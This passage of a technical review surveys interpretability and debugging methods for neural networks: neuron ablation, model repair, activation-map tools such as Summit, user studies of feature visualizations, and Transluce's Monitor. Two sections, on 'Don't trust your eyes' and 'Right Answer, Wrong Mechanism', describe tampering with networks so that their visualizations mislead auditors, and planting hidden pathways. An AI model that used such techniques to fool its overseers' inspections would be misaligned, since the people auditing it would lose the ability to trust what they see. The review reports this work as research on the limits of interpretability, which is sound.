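A later measure, Neural Coverage, drops the threshold and uses how widely activations vary, but this doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues point out that it can fall when someone adds tests. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Its designers tried to fix this by counting only tests that raise the total, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering the same images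 changed the result by up to 10.4%.

All three of DeepFault's designers later worked on *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020), which uses the importance of a network's components, including neurons, to measure how diverse a test set is.

### Repairing the suspects

If a ranking finds the neurons responsible for errors, changing their weights should fix those errors without causing too many new ones. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 repair methods on five image datasets. Eight of the methods locate and change individual neurons or their weights. On average, these lowered accuracy by 1.01% relative to the original, while methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network raised it by 0.17%. The paper suggests that changing single neurons may disrupt how neurons work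 together.

The method most similar to DeepFault in that study was GenMuNN, which scores weights by suspiciousness and then tries random changes to the suspicious ones. It left accuracy unchanged on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Arachne, which uses gradients to find weights that affect failures more than passes, corrected 12.7% of the errors on MNIST. But overall accuracy fell from 97.90% to 97.75%, so it must have introduced slightly more errors than it fixed. On ImageNet it corrected only 0.34% of the errors.

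Recent methods tend to rank neurons or weights by their influence on the output instead of counting how often they are active. *FairFLRep* (2025), which repairs unfair networks, describes an approach that scores each weight leading into the last layer by its effect on the output and by how much the network's error would change if the weight changed. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) ranks layers and then neurons by their contributions, using a faulty network and a clean version of it. An engineer whose network makes ordinary mistakes may not have a clean version to compare it with.

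In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the neurons that contribute to a failure are the best ones to change. They studied language models that write outdated code, such as code that gives a function a setting a newer version no longer accepts. They scored each neuron by its direct contribution to the difference in support between the correct word fragment and the one the model preferred. Separately, they calculated a correction that could change any neuron in the chosen layers, and noted which neurons accounted for most of it.

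The list of neurons chosen by the ranking and the list that the calculated correction relies on had a Jaccard similarity of 0.15 to 0.20 on average, and never above 0.29 in 1,332 cases. Unrelated lists would score about 0.02, so the ranking is informative but misses most of the neurons that the correction relies on. The actual repairs mostly made neurons add something new to the model's running state, rather than strengthening or weakening what they already added.

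Even so, the choice of neurons can make a big difference. On Python tasks with one model, 61.1% of the repaired answers passed their tests when Gu and colleagues chose neurons by their own score, compared with 25.0% and 27.9% for two gradient-based rankings. On another model, the three rankings did about equally well. Averaged over all three models and two programming languages, their full repair method raised the pass rate from 20.1% to 66.7%, much better than the older results on image networks would suggest. They also point out that changing many different sets of neurons can produce the same correction. A successful repair is therefore good evidence that the chosen neurons can change the answer, but only weak evidence that they caused the mistake.

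## NeuralVis and unit removal: does an active neuron matter to the answer?

Switching a neuron off and running the network again is a quicker way to find out whether the neuron affects an answer than repairing the network. *NeuralVis* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2019) describes a browser tool that lets software engineers do this to an image classifier by clicking on its filters.

### Freezing a filter

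The user uploads a trained network and chooses an image or draws one on a sketchpad. NeuralVis displays the network's layers in three dimensions, and the user can rotate them and open them to see the activations. A comparison panel shows two inputs side by side at a chosen layer. The tool can also generate altered images that fool the network, and one of these can be used as an input in the comparison.

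Clicking on a filter freezes it and turns it grey. The program then recalculates the network's activations:

1. It computes the output of the first layer.
2. If the user has frozen a filter in that layer, it replaces the filter's whole channel with zeros.
3. It passes the result to the next layer, where the frozen channel adds nothing to any sum.
4. It repeats this for each layer and displays the new activations.

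The user can therefore watch the later layers change, but a large change there doesn't always affect the answer. Suppose two filters have activations A = 3 and B = 2, and the next layer computes P = A + B and Q = 2B. The network answers "cat" if P is larger than Q, and "dog" otherwise. At first P is 5 and Q is 4, so the answer is cat. Freezing B changes the display more than freezing A does, lowering P to 3 and Q to 0, but the answer is still cat. Freezing A only lowers P to 2, and the answer becomes dog.

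Ten master's students in software engineering tested NeuralVis on their own laptops. They used LeNet, a small network trained on the MNIST digits, and VGG-12, a larger one trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They had an hour for four tasks:

- describing the structure of both networks
- drawing some inputs and having LeNet classify them
- describing how LeNet's intermediate activations differed between two inputs
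- highlighting the features of an image that determined VGG-12's answer

All ten students finished in time. They considered some filters important and others useless, which Zhang and colleagues take as proof that the tool gives people a sense of which neurons matter. But the researchers did not check the students' choices against any measured effect, so the study would have come out the same even if the students had been wrong about every filter. The researchers could have used NeuralVis to freeze the "important" filters, then the "useless" ones, and compared the changes in the network's answers.

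*NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) compares an image with whole classes rather than with one other image. Each neuron has a horizontal bar that is darker at the activation values more of a class's images produce, so the user can see the spread that an average in ActiVis would hide. In the paper's example, an invented security analyst studies a cat photograph that the network classifies as a dog after one pixel is altered. In the last two layers, the altered image's activations are far from those of most dog images, while the original's are close to those of other cat images.

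The analyst wonders whether this distance could help detect such attacks. It might, but one pair of images isn't enough to tell how often an ordinary photograph of an unusual dog would stand out in the same way. Like ActiVis, the tool can't remove neurons, and the paper describes no user study.

### Does removing a class-specific unit do more damage?

Anyone who sees a channel that is active for one class and quiet for the rest will probably assume that the network needs it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this assumption on three image classifiers, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They gave each unit a selectivity score, based on its average activation for each class:

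selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8, while one with the same average for every class scores 0.

They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on the test set. On MNIST, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a correlation of 0.095). On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less, but this came mostly from the early layers, with no relationship in the later ones. On ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or generating images that activate a unit as much as possible, might be misleading. But they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, and left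 open whether the same was true of units that detect features such as wheels.

Their measure of damage covered the whole test set. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) looked at each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 types of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Each class had the same number of test images, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

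For more than half of the units in the network's last layer of filters, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes would be big partly by chance, so the researchers also removed random blends of units for comparison. Removing a blend lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing a single unit did.

Removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class. Predicting which class that would be was harder. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict it from a unit's selectivity for every class, and it was right 38% of the time on networks it hadn't seen. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but users may still be wrong more often than right if they judge which answers depend on a unit by the class it is most selective for.

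#### Removing a few units at once

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed small groups of units from another network that classified the same 365 scenes. For each class, they measured how well the network could tell it from all the others, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. They ranked the 512 units in the last layer of filters by the damage each did on the training images, then tested the groups on separate images, so that flukes in the ranking would not inflate the result. These are the figures for ski resorts:

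| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units only lowered the network's accuracy across all classes from 53.3% to 52.6%. Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's own top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

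The four most important units for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses, which makes sense. But Bau and colleagues selected these units by their measured effect and only then looked at what activated them. A user of an activation viewer has to do the reverse and guess a unit's effect from what it responds to.

Their experiments on a network that generates pictures of churches are closer to that situation. They picked the 20 units whose activity best matched the trees in the pictures, and removing these units reduced the tree area by 53.3%. Picking units by their activity worked, but almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also have helped produce it.

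### How the results fit together

These findings are compatible because one concerns accuracy on individual classes and the other concerns overall accuracy. Removing a unit that only a few classes depend on can severely reduce accuracy on those classes while barely changing overall accuracy, whereas removing a less selective unit may slightly reduce accuracy on every class. A unit's selectivity can therefore predict the damage to one class without predicting the total damage. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the same network.

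Combining layers may also have hidden a relationship between selectivity and importance. Suppose an early layer has units with selectivity 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. A later layer has units with selectivity 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit lowers accuracy more, but across all four units, removing the more selective ones lowers it less. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) uses it to explain results on small networks, where selectivity was a poor guide to importance across the whole network but a useful one within a layer. It can't be the full explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also checked layer by layer and did not find that selective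 units mattered more.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need class-selective units by training them with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising it raised one network's accuracy by over 2%, and in another it cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Rewarding it lowered accuracy in every network they tried. Networks can therefore do well without strongly class-specific units. However, a finished network that an engineer is debugging may still rely heavily on the class-specific units it learned.

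Most of these experiments used older image classifiers built from filters. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar result for an audio model, where removing 26 neurons linked to classical music and jazz harmed genre classification but removing random neurons did not. By contrast, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that in the deeper half of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, removing the activation patterns most correlated with a class harmed other classes more than that one. Patterns chosen by their contribution to the output were better targets. A viewer that ranks units by activity could therefore point users to the wrong units in this type of network.

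### Objections to removal

Removing a unit can understate its role when another unit does the same job, as in the earlier example with a capped sum. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some features represented in more than one unit of an image classifier. Amjad and colleagues therefore removed units in growing groups instead of one at a time.

Choosing which units to remove together is difficult. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 possible pairs and far too many groups of 20 to test. Bau and colleagues ranked units one at a time, which could miss a pair in which either unit can compensate for the loss of the other. Even so, removing the groups they found reduced accuracy almost to chance, so any such units they missed were not enough for the network to recognise the classes.

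Tests that remove groups of units also need a random control, because removing enough units of any kind harms the network's performance. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) includes this control, which ChannelExplorer's removal experiment lacked. The researchers ranked a classifier's channels by how strongly each was concentrated on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed 70% of them while the network classified other Birman cats. The network's probability for the class was 0.61 when they removed the top-ranked channels first, 0.83 when they removed channels at random and 0.88 when they removed the lowest-ranked channels first.

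Other units can also compensate for the removed one. If the removed unit was suppressing a later unit, the later unit becomes more active and may take over part of its function, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. NeuralVis displays the later layers after a freeze, so a user could look for channels that have become more active and freeze those too.

#### Activations outside the normal range

Removing a unit means replacing its activation with another value, which can distort the computation in the rest of the network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of the unit's information "deletion" and the insertion of false information "spoofing". Only deletion reflects the unit's importance, because spoofing can make later layers respond as if to another input, or in a way they never did during training.

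Setting a unit to its average activation can do more damage than setting it to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that many channels are at zero for most images. If a bed channel has an activation of 10 for five images in a hundred and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.5. Setting it to 0.5 adds a weak bed signal to the 95 images that had none. In a few of Amjad and colleagues' tests, however, networks performed slightly better with the average than with zero.

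Li and Janson's solution, optimal ablation, searches for the constant value that changes the network's outputs least on average. Zero is also a constant and deletes just as much information, so any extra damage it does must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the average. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing. But the components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, and the proportions could be quite different for a channel in an image classifier, where zero is often a normal value.

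Even a normal value for one neuron can create an abnormal combination with another neuron's value. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the activations of two neurons always fall within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but copying the first neuron's value from the first case into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, and pernicious if, for instance, it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate.

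Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways of the second type in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence, but many interventions that produced the expected answer did so by activating them. In unmodified versions of three of the models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In the fourth, about 30% did in one experiment, where a program searched for an effective intervention without using the direction that normally carries the answer. The test can miss cases where each neuron stays within its range but the combination is abnormal. The risk is probably greater for strong steering and for interventions found by a search than for freezing a single filter that is often at zero.

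### ConceptTracer and the difference between encoded and used information

In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) return to viewing activations without removing units, but they add a safeguard against chance patterns. Their dashboard lists neurons that respond to concepts the user has defined. They tried it on TabPFN, a network for tabular data, with diagnoses such as heart failure as the concepts. They used the network to predict outcomes such as death in hospital from emergency department records.

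The dashboard gives two scores to each pair of a neuron and a concept, here a diagnosis. Saliency measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has the diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1. Selectivity is that saliency divided by the sum of the neuron's saliencies for all the diagnoses. If there are three diagnoses and a neuron's saliencies for them are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, its selectivity for the first is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

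To calculate a p-value, the program shuffles the patients' diagnoses so that they no longer match the activations, recalculates the scores, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data. The 4,608 neurons and 660 diagnostic codes and categories form about 3 million pairs, and around 150,000 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Knauer and colleagues therefore correct for the number of comparisons. After this correction, less than 1% of the neurons had a significant link to a diagnosis on both scores.

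This improves on judging by eye, but a small p-value only means that the link is unlikely to be chance, and doesn't show that the neuron affects the output. The scores use only the activations and the diagnoses, so cutting every connection leading out of a neuron would leave its saliency, selectivity and p-value unchanged, even though the neuron could no longer affect any prediction.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, make the same distinction between information that neurons encode and information that the network uses, and find that the two overlap but are not the same. They ranked the neurons of a multilingual language model by how well each revealed grammatical properties such as gender or tense. One ranking was best at finding small groups of neurons from which a separate classifier could read a property. But changing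 the neurons picked by a different ranking, based only on the difference in average activation, had more effect on the model's own output.

Their experiments also show that a neuron isn't necessarily unused just because removing it has little effect. Zeroing the top 50 neurons for gender in Spanish, in an early layer, made the model wrong only 1% of the time. When they pushed the same 50 neurons towards the typical values for the other gender, the model was wrong 49% of the time, and in 37% of all cases it gave the right word in the wrong gender. The push was up to eight times the average difference between the genders, so it may have taken some neurons outside their normal range.

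Knauer and colleagues suggest steering as future work, to reduce the influence of neurons linked to bias. Antverg and Belinkov's results are a good reason to try steering at several strengths, since a test that only zeroes neurons could make an influential one seem to have little effect.

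## Summit: maps of active channels, and whether people can read them

ConceptTracer lists neurons one at a time, so a user can't see how they are connected. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes a browser tool that draws a map for each class an image network can recognise. Each map shows the channels most active for the class's images, with lines for the strongest connections between them. The researchers mapped all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 1.2 million photographs and the classifier InceptionV1. Each map covers nine of the network's layers.

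### From photographs to a map

The program runs every photograph through the network and reduces each channel's grid to its largest value, because an average would weaken a feature that occupies only a small part of the image. Within each layer, it divides each channel's value by the layer's total to get that channel's share. It then records channels from the largest share down, as long as their combined share stays within 3%. If the largest shares are 1.2%, 1.0%, 0.7% and 0.5%, it records the first three, which add up to 2.9%. Recording a fixed number of channels would be simpler, but it would include weak channels for an image with one dominant channel.

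The program then counts how many images in each class had a given channel on this list. In a class of 1,200 photographs, one channel might have a count of 900 and another a count of 3.

The lines on the map come from a second count. Before the network applies its fixed function, a channel in one layer is a sum of contributions from the channels in the layer before:

Yⱼ = X₁ ∗ K₁ⱼ + X₂ ∗ K₂ⱼ + …

Here Xᵢ is the grid of earlier channel i, Kᵢⱼ is the part of filter j that reads that channel, and ∗ means sliding the filter across the grid. Each term is a grid, and its largest value is the influence of channel i on channel j for that image. For each later channel, the program records the five earlier channels with the most influence. It counts how often it recorded each pair across the class's images.

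Taking the largest value can give a misleading ranking. Suppose that three earlier channels contribute to a later one at two positions in an image:

| Earlier channel | Position 1 | Position 2 | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Scales | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Water | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −1 | 4 | |

The later channel is active only at position 2, entirely because of the scales, but the hand channel has the highest influence. The water channel has an influence of 0, although it kept the later channel inactive at position 1.

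These counts produce a graph with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand connections, far too many to draw. To choose the most important channels, Hohman and colleagues used Personalized PageRank, a version of a method for ranking web pages. A channel's score depends partly on its own activity count and partly on the scores of the channels connected to it, with stronger connections counting more. The program repeats the calculation 100 times, then keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer until they make up 7.5% of that layer's total score.

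### Using the map

Summit opens with a scatterplot in which each dot is a class and classes with similar activity counts are close together. A list below it shows the network's accuracy on each class and a small chart of the probabilities it gave. Users can sort the list by accuracy to find the classes the network gets wrong most often.

Clicking on a class opens its map, with the earliest layer at the bottom. Each channel appears as a feature visualization, which is larger if the channel was among the most active for more of the class's images. Thicker lines between channels mean more frequent influence. Pointing at a channel highlights its connections and shows ten image patches from the dataset that activate it most. The researchers did all the heavy calculation in advance, so users need only a browser.

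The accuracy figures are the tool's main link to how well the network performs. Each map combines all of a class's images, including those the network got wrong, so it can't show how the misclassified images differed from the rest. But the method works on image sets of any size, so an engineer could draw separate maps for correct and misclassified images.

### The fish and the hands

Hohman and colleagues examined the map for the tench, a yellow-brown fish that InceptionV1 recognises accurately. In the early layers, they found no channels for fish or water, but many for fingers, hands and people. The first channels for fish and scales appeared in a middle layer, and they responded to the fish's body rather than its eyes, face or fins. Many of the example patches contained fingers. The researchers then opened the original photographs and saw that most showed a person holding a tench.

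The Summit paper concluded that the network uses people detectors to represent the class. By comparison, the map for lionfish, which people rarely hold because their spines are venomous, had no people detectors.

This is a useful discovery about the photographs, but it is weaker evidence about how the network recognises tench. A channel that responds to hands will be active for photographs of hands whether or not the network uses it to identify the fish. The comparison with lionfish doesn't help, because photographs of lionfish rarely contain hands. The paper doesn't report a direct test, such as covering the hands or removing the hand channels and checking whether the network still classifies the photographs as tench.

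Hohman and colleagues call their maps attribution graphs. In Summit, "attribution" means a channel's estimated influence on a channel in the next layer, rather than the usual sense of a contribution to the output. The top row of the map is the last of the nine layers, not the network's answer, so none of the lines measures an effect on the answer. The researchers also didn't test any of the lines by intervention, for instance by switching off an earlier channel to see whether the later one became less active. Later tools for language models draw graphs that continue to the answer, each for a single prompt.

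Frequent activity can also be a poor sign of importance. Hohman and colleagues found five channels that were highly active whatever the image, including one that responded to the image's frame. They redrew all the maps without these channels, which had appeared important for many classes because Summit counts activity for each class without comparing it with the others. DeepFault's scores had a similar problem with neurons that were active in every test.

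### Can people tell what a channel responds to?

Labels such as "hand" and "scales" came from people looking at pictures of each channel. If they misread the pictures, the map would mislead them even if every count was right. The Summit paper has no user study, but other researchers have tested how well people can read pictures like these. Their experiments test only whether people understand a unit, which doesn't show that they understand why the network made a decision.

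Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) also used InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. They also saw reference images for the unit, which were either feature visualizations or other photographs from the dataset.

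Participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% with photographs. With no reference pictures, they did little better than guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. This experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same ranking. The second experiment also found no significant difference between lay people and people familiar with image networks, which is encouraging for tools meant for non-specialists.

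Accuracy depended heavily on the number of reference pictures. With a single picture, it was only 65% for a feature visualization and 73% for a photograph. Summit shows one feature visualization per channel until the user points at the channel, so someone who only skims the map may often misread it. Pointing at a channel brings up image patches, which should help.

### Which part of the image matters?

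Feature visualizations may have an advantage over photographs. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the face, so they may not show whether a unit responds to the eyes or the whole face. A feature visualization, being artificial, might contain only the part that activates the unit.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by asking people to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph. For each unit, they took a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square 40% as wide as the image. A program tried every position for the square and chose the two that left the unit's activation lowest and highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

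There were five groups, and each had different reference pictures:

- nine feature visualizations
- nine photographs that strongly activated the unit
- five photographs and four feature visualizations
- nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch
- no pictures

Each group had 50 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants had to choose which image a machine would favour, and the instructions did not mention units or activations. Those in the groups with pictures had to get a full set of practice questions right before continuing. Everyone then answered 18 main questions, each about a different unit, and three easy ones to check whether they were paying attention.

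The "experts" in this study were the paper's two first authors, who answered every question in all five conditions. They had designed the task and saw the same photographs several times. Their scores are therefore an estimate of the best that people could do, and only weak evidence of how specialists in general would perform.

The crowd workers were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations, according to the paper's abstract (the results section gives 67%), and 60% of the time with no pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. Feature visualizations had no significant advantage over simpler pictures, with which the workers were right 66% to 67% of the time. The two experts did only 1% to 6% better than the crowd.

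People could beat chance without the reference pictures because some squares covered something obviously important. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have been right 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. Neither rule uses any information about the unit, yet people who saw the reference pictures did only about four points better.

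Photographs no longer had the clear lead they had in the earlier experiment. This may be because participants in the earlier task could match the general content of two different photographs. In the new task, both copies came from the same photograph, so participants had to know which part of it mattered. The use of crowd workers was probably not the reason, because Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier task online with 260 people, who scored 84% with photographs and 65% with feature visualizations.

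Difficulty also varied a lot between units. Participants did very well on a few and worse than chance on one, and they tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects. The squares were all the same size and often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have made some questions harder than necessary.

Even a perfect score would not have meant that participants understood the network's decisions, because they were predicting changes in one unit that made little difference to its answer. The researchers compared the network's five most likely answers before and after adding a square. The two lists overlapped for 97.8% of the images, so the researchers concluded that the squares had little effect on the network's predictions.

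### Newer networks and ordinary images

InceptionV1 is an old network, and larger or more accurate ones might have units that are easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared it with eight other networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. InceptionV1 has 6.8 million weights, while the largest of the others has 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers again used the task with two different photographs, and collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units.

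No newer network had units that were easier to understand than InceptionV1's. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Feature visualizations were less helpful than photographs in every network where the researchers tried both.

The 80% score was for the photographs that activated a unit most and least. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, such as one at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell nearly to chance when they were feature visualizations.

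This is a serious problem for a tool like Summit, which records a channel when it is among the most active for an image, even if other images activate that channel much more strongly. The pictures on the map could therefore be a poor guide to what the channel responded to in many of the images Summit counted.

Testing every unit on people is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated a cost of about $25,000 for InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes a program that makes the same choices instead of people.

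### When feature visualizations mislead

People may read a feature visualization correctly and still be wrong about the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved this by building a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has a feature visualization of a donut. They took an existing feather unit F and donut unit D, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an artificial image. They then connected these to three new units:

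B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is very large. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals the feather unit F. For an artificial image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals the donut unit D. Feature visualization uses only artificial images, so it produces a donut for unit A.

Geirhos and colleagues used this method to scramble the pictures for InceptionV1's whole last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. A different method made the pictures for all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly identical without changing that network's accuracy.

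Both methods require someone to tamper with the network, so they mainly matter to outside auditors who don't trust its developer. To see whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, the researchers generated feature visualizations for InceptionV1's classes and ran them through the unmodified network. They compared the activations in each layer with those for real photographs of the same class. In about the first two thirds of the layers, a class's feature visualization was no more similar to its photographs than photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

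Some difference is reasonable in the earliest layers, since an artificial image of a cat needn't have the same colours and textures as a real one. But the difference continued into layers that respond to parts of objects. The test covered only the units for the network's final classes, so results could be better or worse for channels in the middle of the network, where most of the channels in Summit's maps are.

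Feature visualization also calls for caution on mathematical grounds, because it searches only for a unit's highest activation, and we can infer little about a function from its highest point alone. Suppose two units each take a single number x between 0 and 1. The first unit's activation equals x. The second unit's activation is 0 until x reaches 0.9, then rises steadily to 1. Both have their lowest activation at x = 0 and their highest at x = 1, so pictures of the two extremes would be the same. But at x = 0.8, the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is 0.

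Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the two extremes doesn't guarantee a better prediction of an activation than always guessing the midpoint. It doesn't even guarantee that someone can tell whether an activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. A guarantee requires much stronger assumptions, such as the unit being a straight-line function of a single number.

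Feature visualizations can still be useful despite the proof, because a method can work often without being guaranteed to work. In the experiments on InceptionV1, people predicted activations better with them than without them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form ideas about a network but not to confirm those ideas, and always combining the visualizations with dataset examples. They also warn that dataset examples can be manipulated.

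### Better pictures

Most of these experiments used a feature visualization method from 2017, and newer methods produce clearer images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called MACO. It treats an image as a combination of waves, each with a strength and a position. It fixes the strengths at their average for natural photographs and adjusts only the positions, which prevents the fine repeating patterns that often spoil artificial images.

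The researchers tested MACO on 174 people with a task like the one with the two covered copies. Participants did significantly better with MACO than with the 2017 method or no pictures, while the 2017 method was not significantly better than no pictures. Compared with no pictures, the two versions of MACO multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2 and 2.5. Doubling the odds would take someone from 60% right answers to 75%. Of the three networks tested, the vision transformer was the hardest to understand.

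This study used output units, which represent whole classes such as peacock or broccoli and are easier to name than a channel in the middle of a network. In a pilot study that placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment, people with no pictures were already right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues then moved that square onto another object or another part of the same one. Output units are closer to the network's decision than channels are, but participants only compared the support for one class in two copies and did not have to predict which class the network would choose.

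*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts with real images that activate a unit, then adjusts an artificial image until its activations in several layers have a similar spread to those of the real images. For units inside the network, it also weights the activations by how much they contribute to the chosen unit. Summit's activity counts lack this weighting, so they can include a channel for grass that is active in most photographs of birds but doesn't contribute to a unit that detects beaks.

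In a test with 42 people and nine units from inside a network, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 method. If there were 126 answers for each method, which would fit these percentages, VITAL led MACO by only eight answers. The scores are much higher than in the 2021 experiment, but that experiment used a different network and different photographs, so the increase doesn't show that people have become better at the task. Görgün and colleagues also report that participants had low confidence in some of the pictures of inner units.

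Another 58 people rated the pictures and described some of them in their own words, and VITAL did best again. In one part, they rated how well each picture matched real images that strongly activated the unit, which favours VITAL because it makes its pictures by imitating such images. The written descriptions are better evidence because participants had no class name or real images to guide them, but that part covered only whole classes.

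Neither the MACO study nor the VITAL study compared its new pictures with ordinary photographs on the covering task. In the earlier experiments, photographs helped at least as much as the 2017 method, so it isn't clear that a tool's designer should replace them with either new method. According to *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), there is still no accepted measure of how well people can interpret such images.

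Changing the units shown in a map could help readers more than changing the pictures that illustrate them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares ordinary neurons with learned features, which are units of a second network trained to re-express the first network's activations in more readable parts. In a blind comparison, people found the learned features easier to interpret. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants see a learned feature's pictures and then either describe the feature or click where they expect it in a new image. Someone reading a map like Summit's has a similar task, with no pair of answers to choose from.

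## Transluce's Monitor: from active neurons to a tested explanation

Monitor, a browser tool that the research lab Transluce released in October 2024, describes a language model's neurons in words, because pictures like Summit's are little help with neurons that respond to text. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the tool in *Monitor*, built it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. The user types a prompt, reads the reply and sees which neurons were unusually active, grouped into themes such as Bible verses. The user can then suppress the neurons in a theme and have the model answer again, so Monitor combines browsing, as in ActiVis, with a removal test like the one in NeuralVis.

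### Writing 458,752 descriptions

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the basic method in 2023. GPT-4 wrote a description of every neuron in GPT-2, an older model, and scored how well each description matched the neuron's activations. OpenAI called the descriptions imperfect, and their average score was 0.151, where 1 is a perfect match.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, adapted this method to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

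1. They ran a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web text through the model, and saved the excerpts that activated each neuron most.
2. A version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the strongly activating words marked, and wrote 25 candidate descriptions.
3. Another model, called the simulator, read each candidate and predicted the neuron's activation at every word of 25 new excerpts. Twenty of these activated the neuron strongly and five were random.
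4. The program calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and kept the candidate with the highest score.

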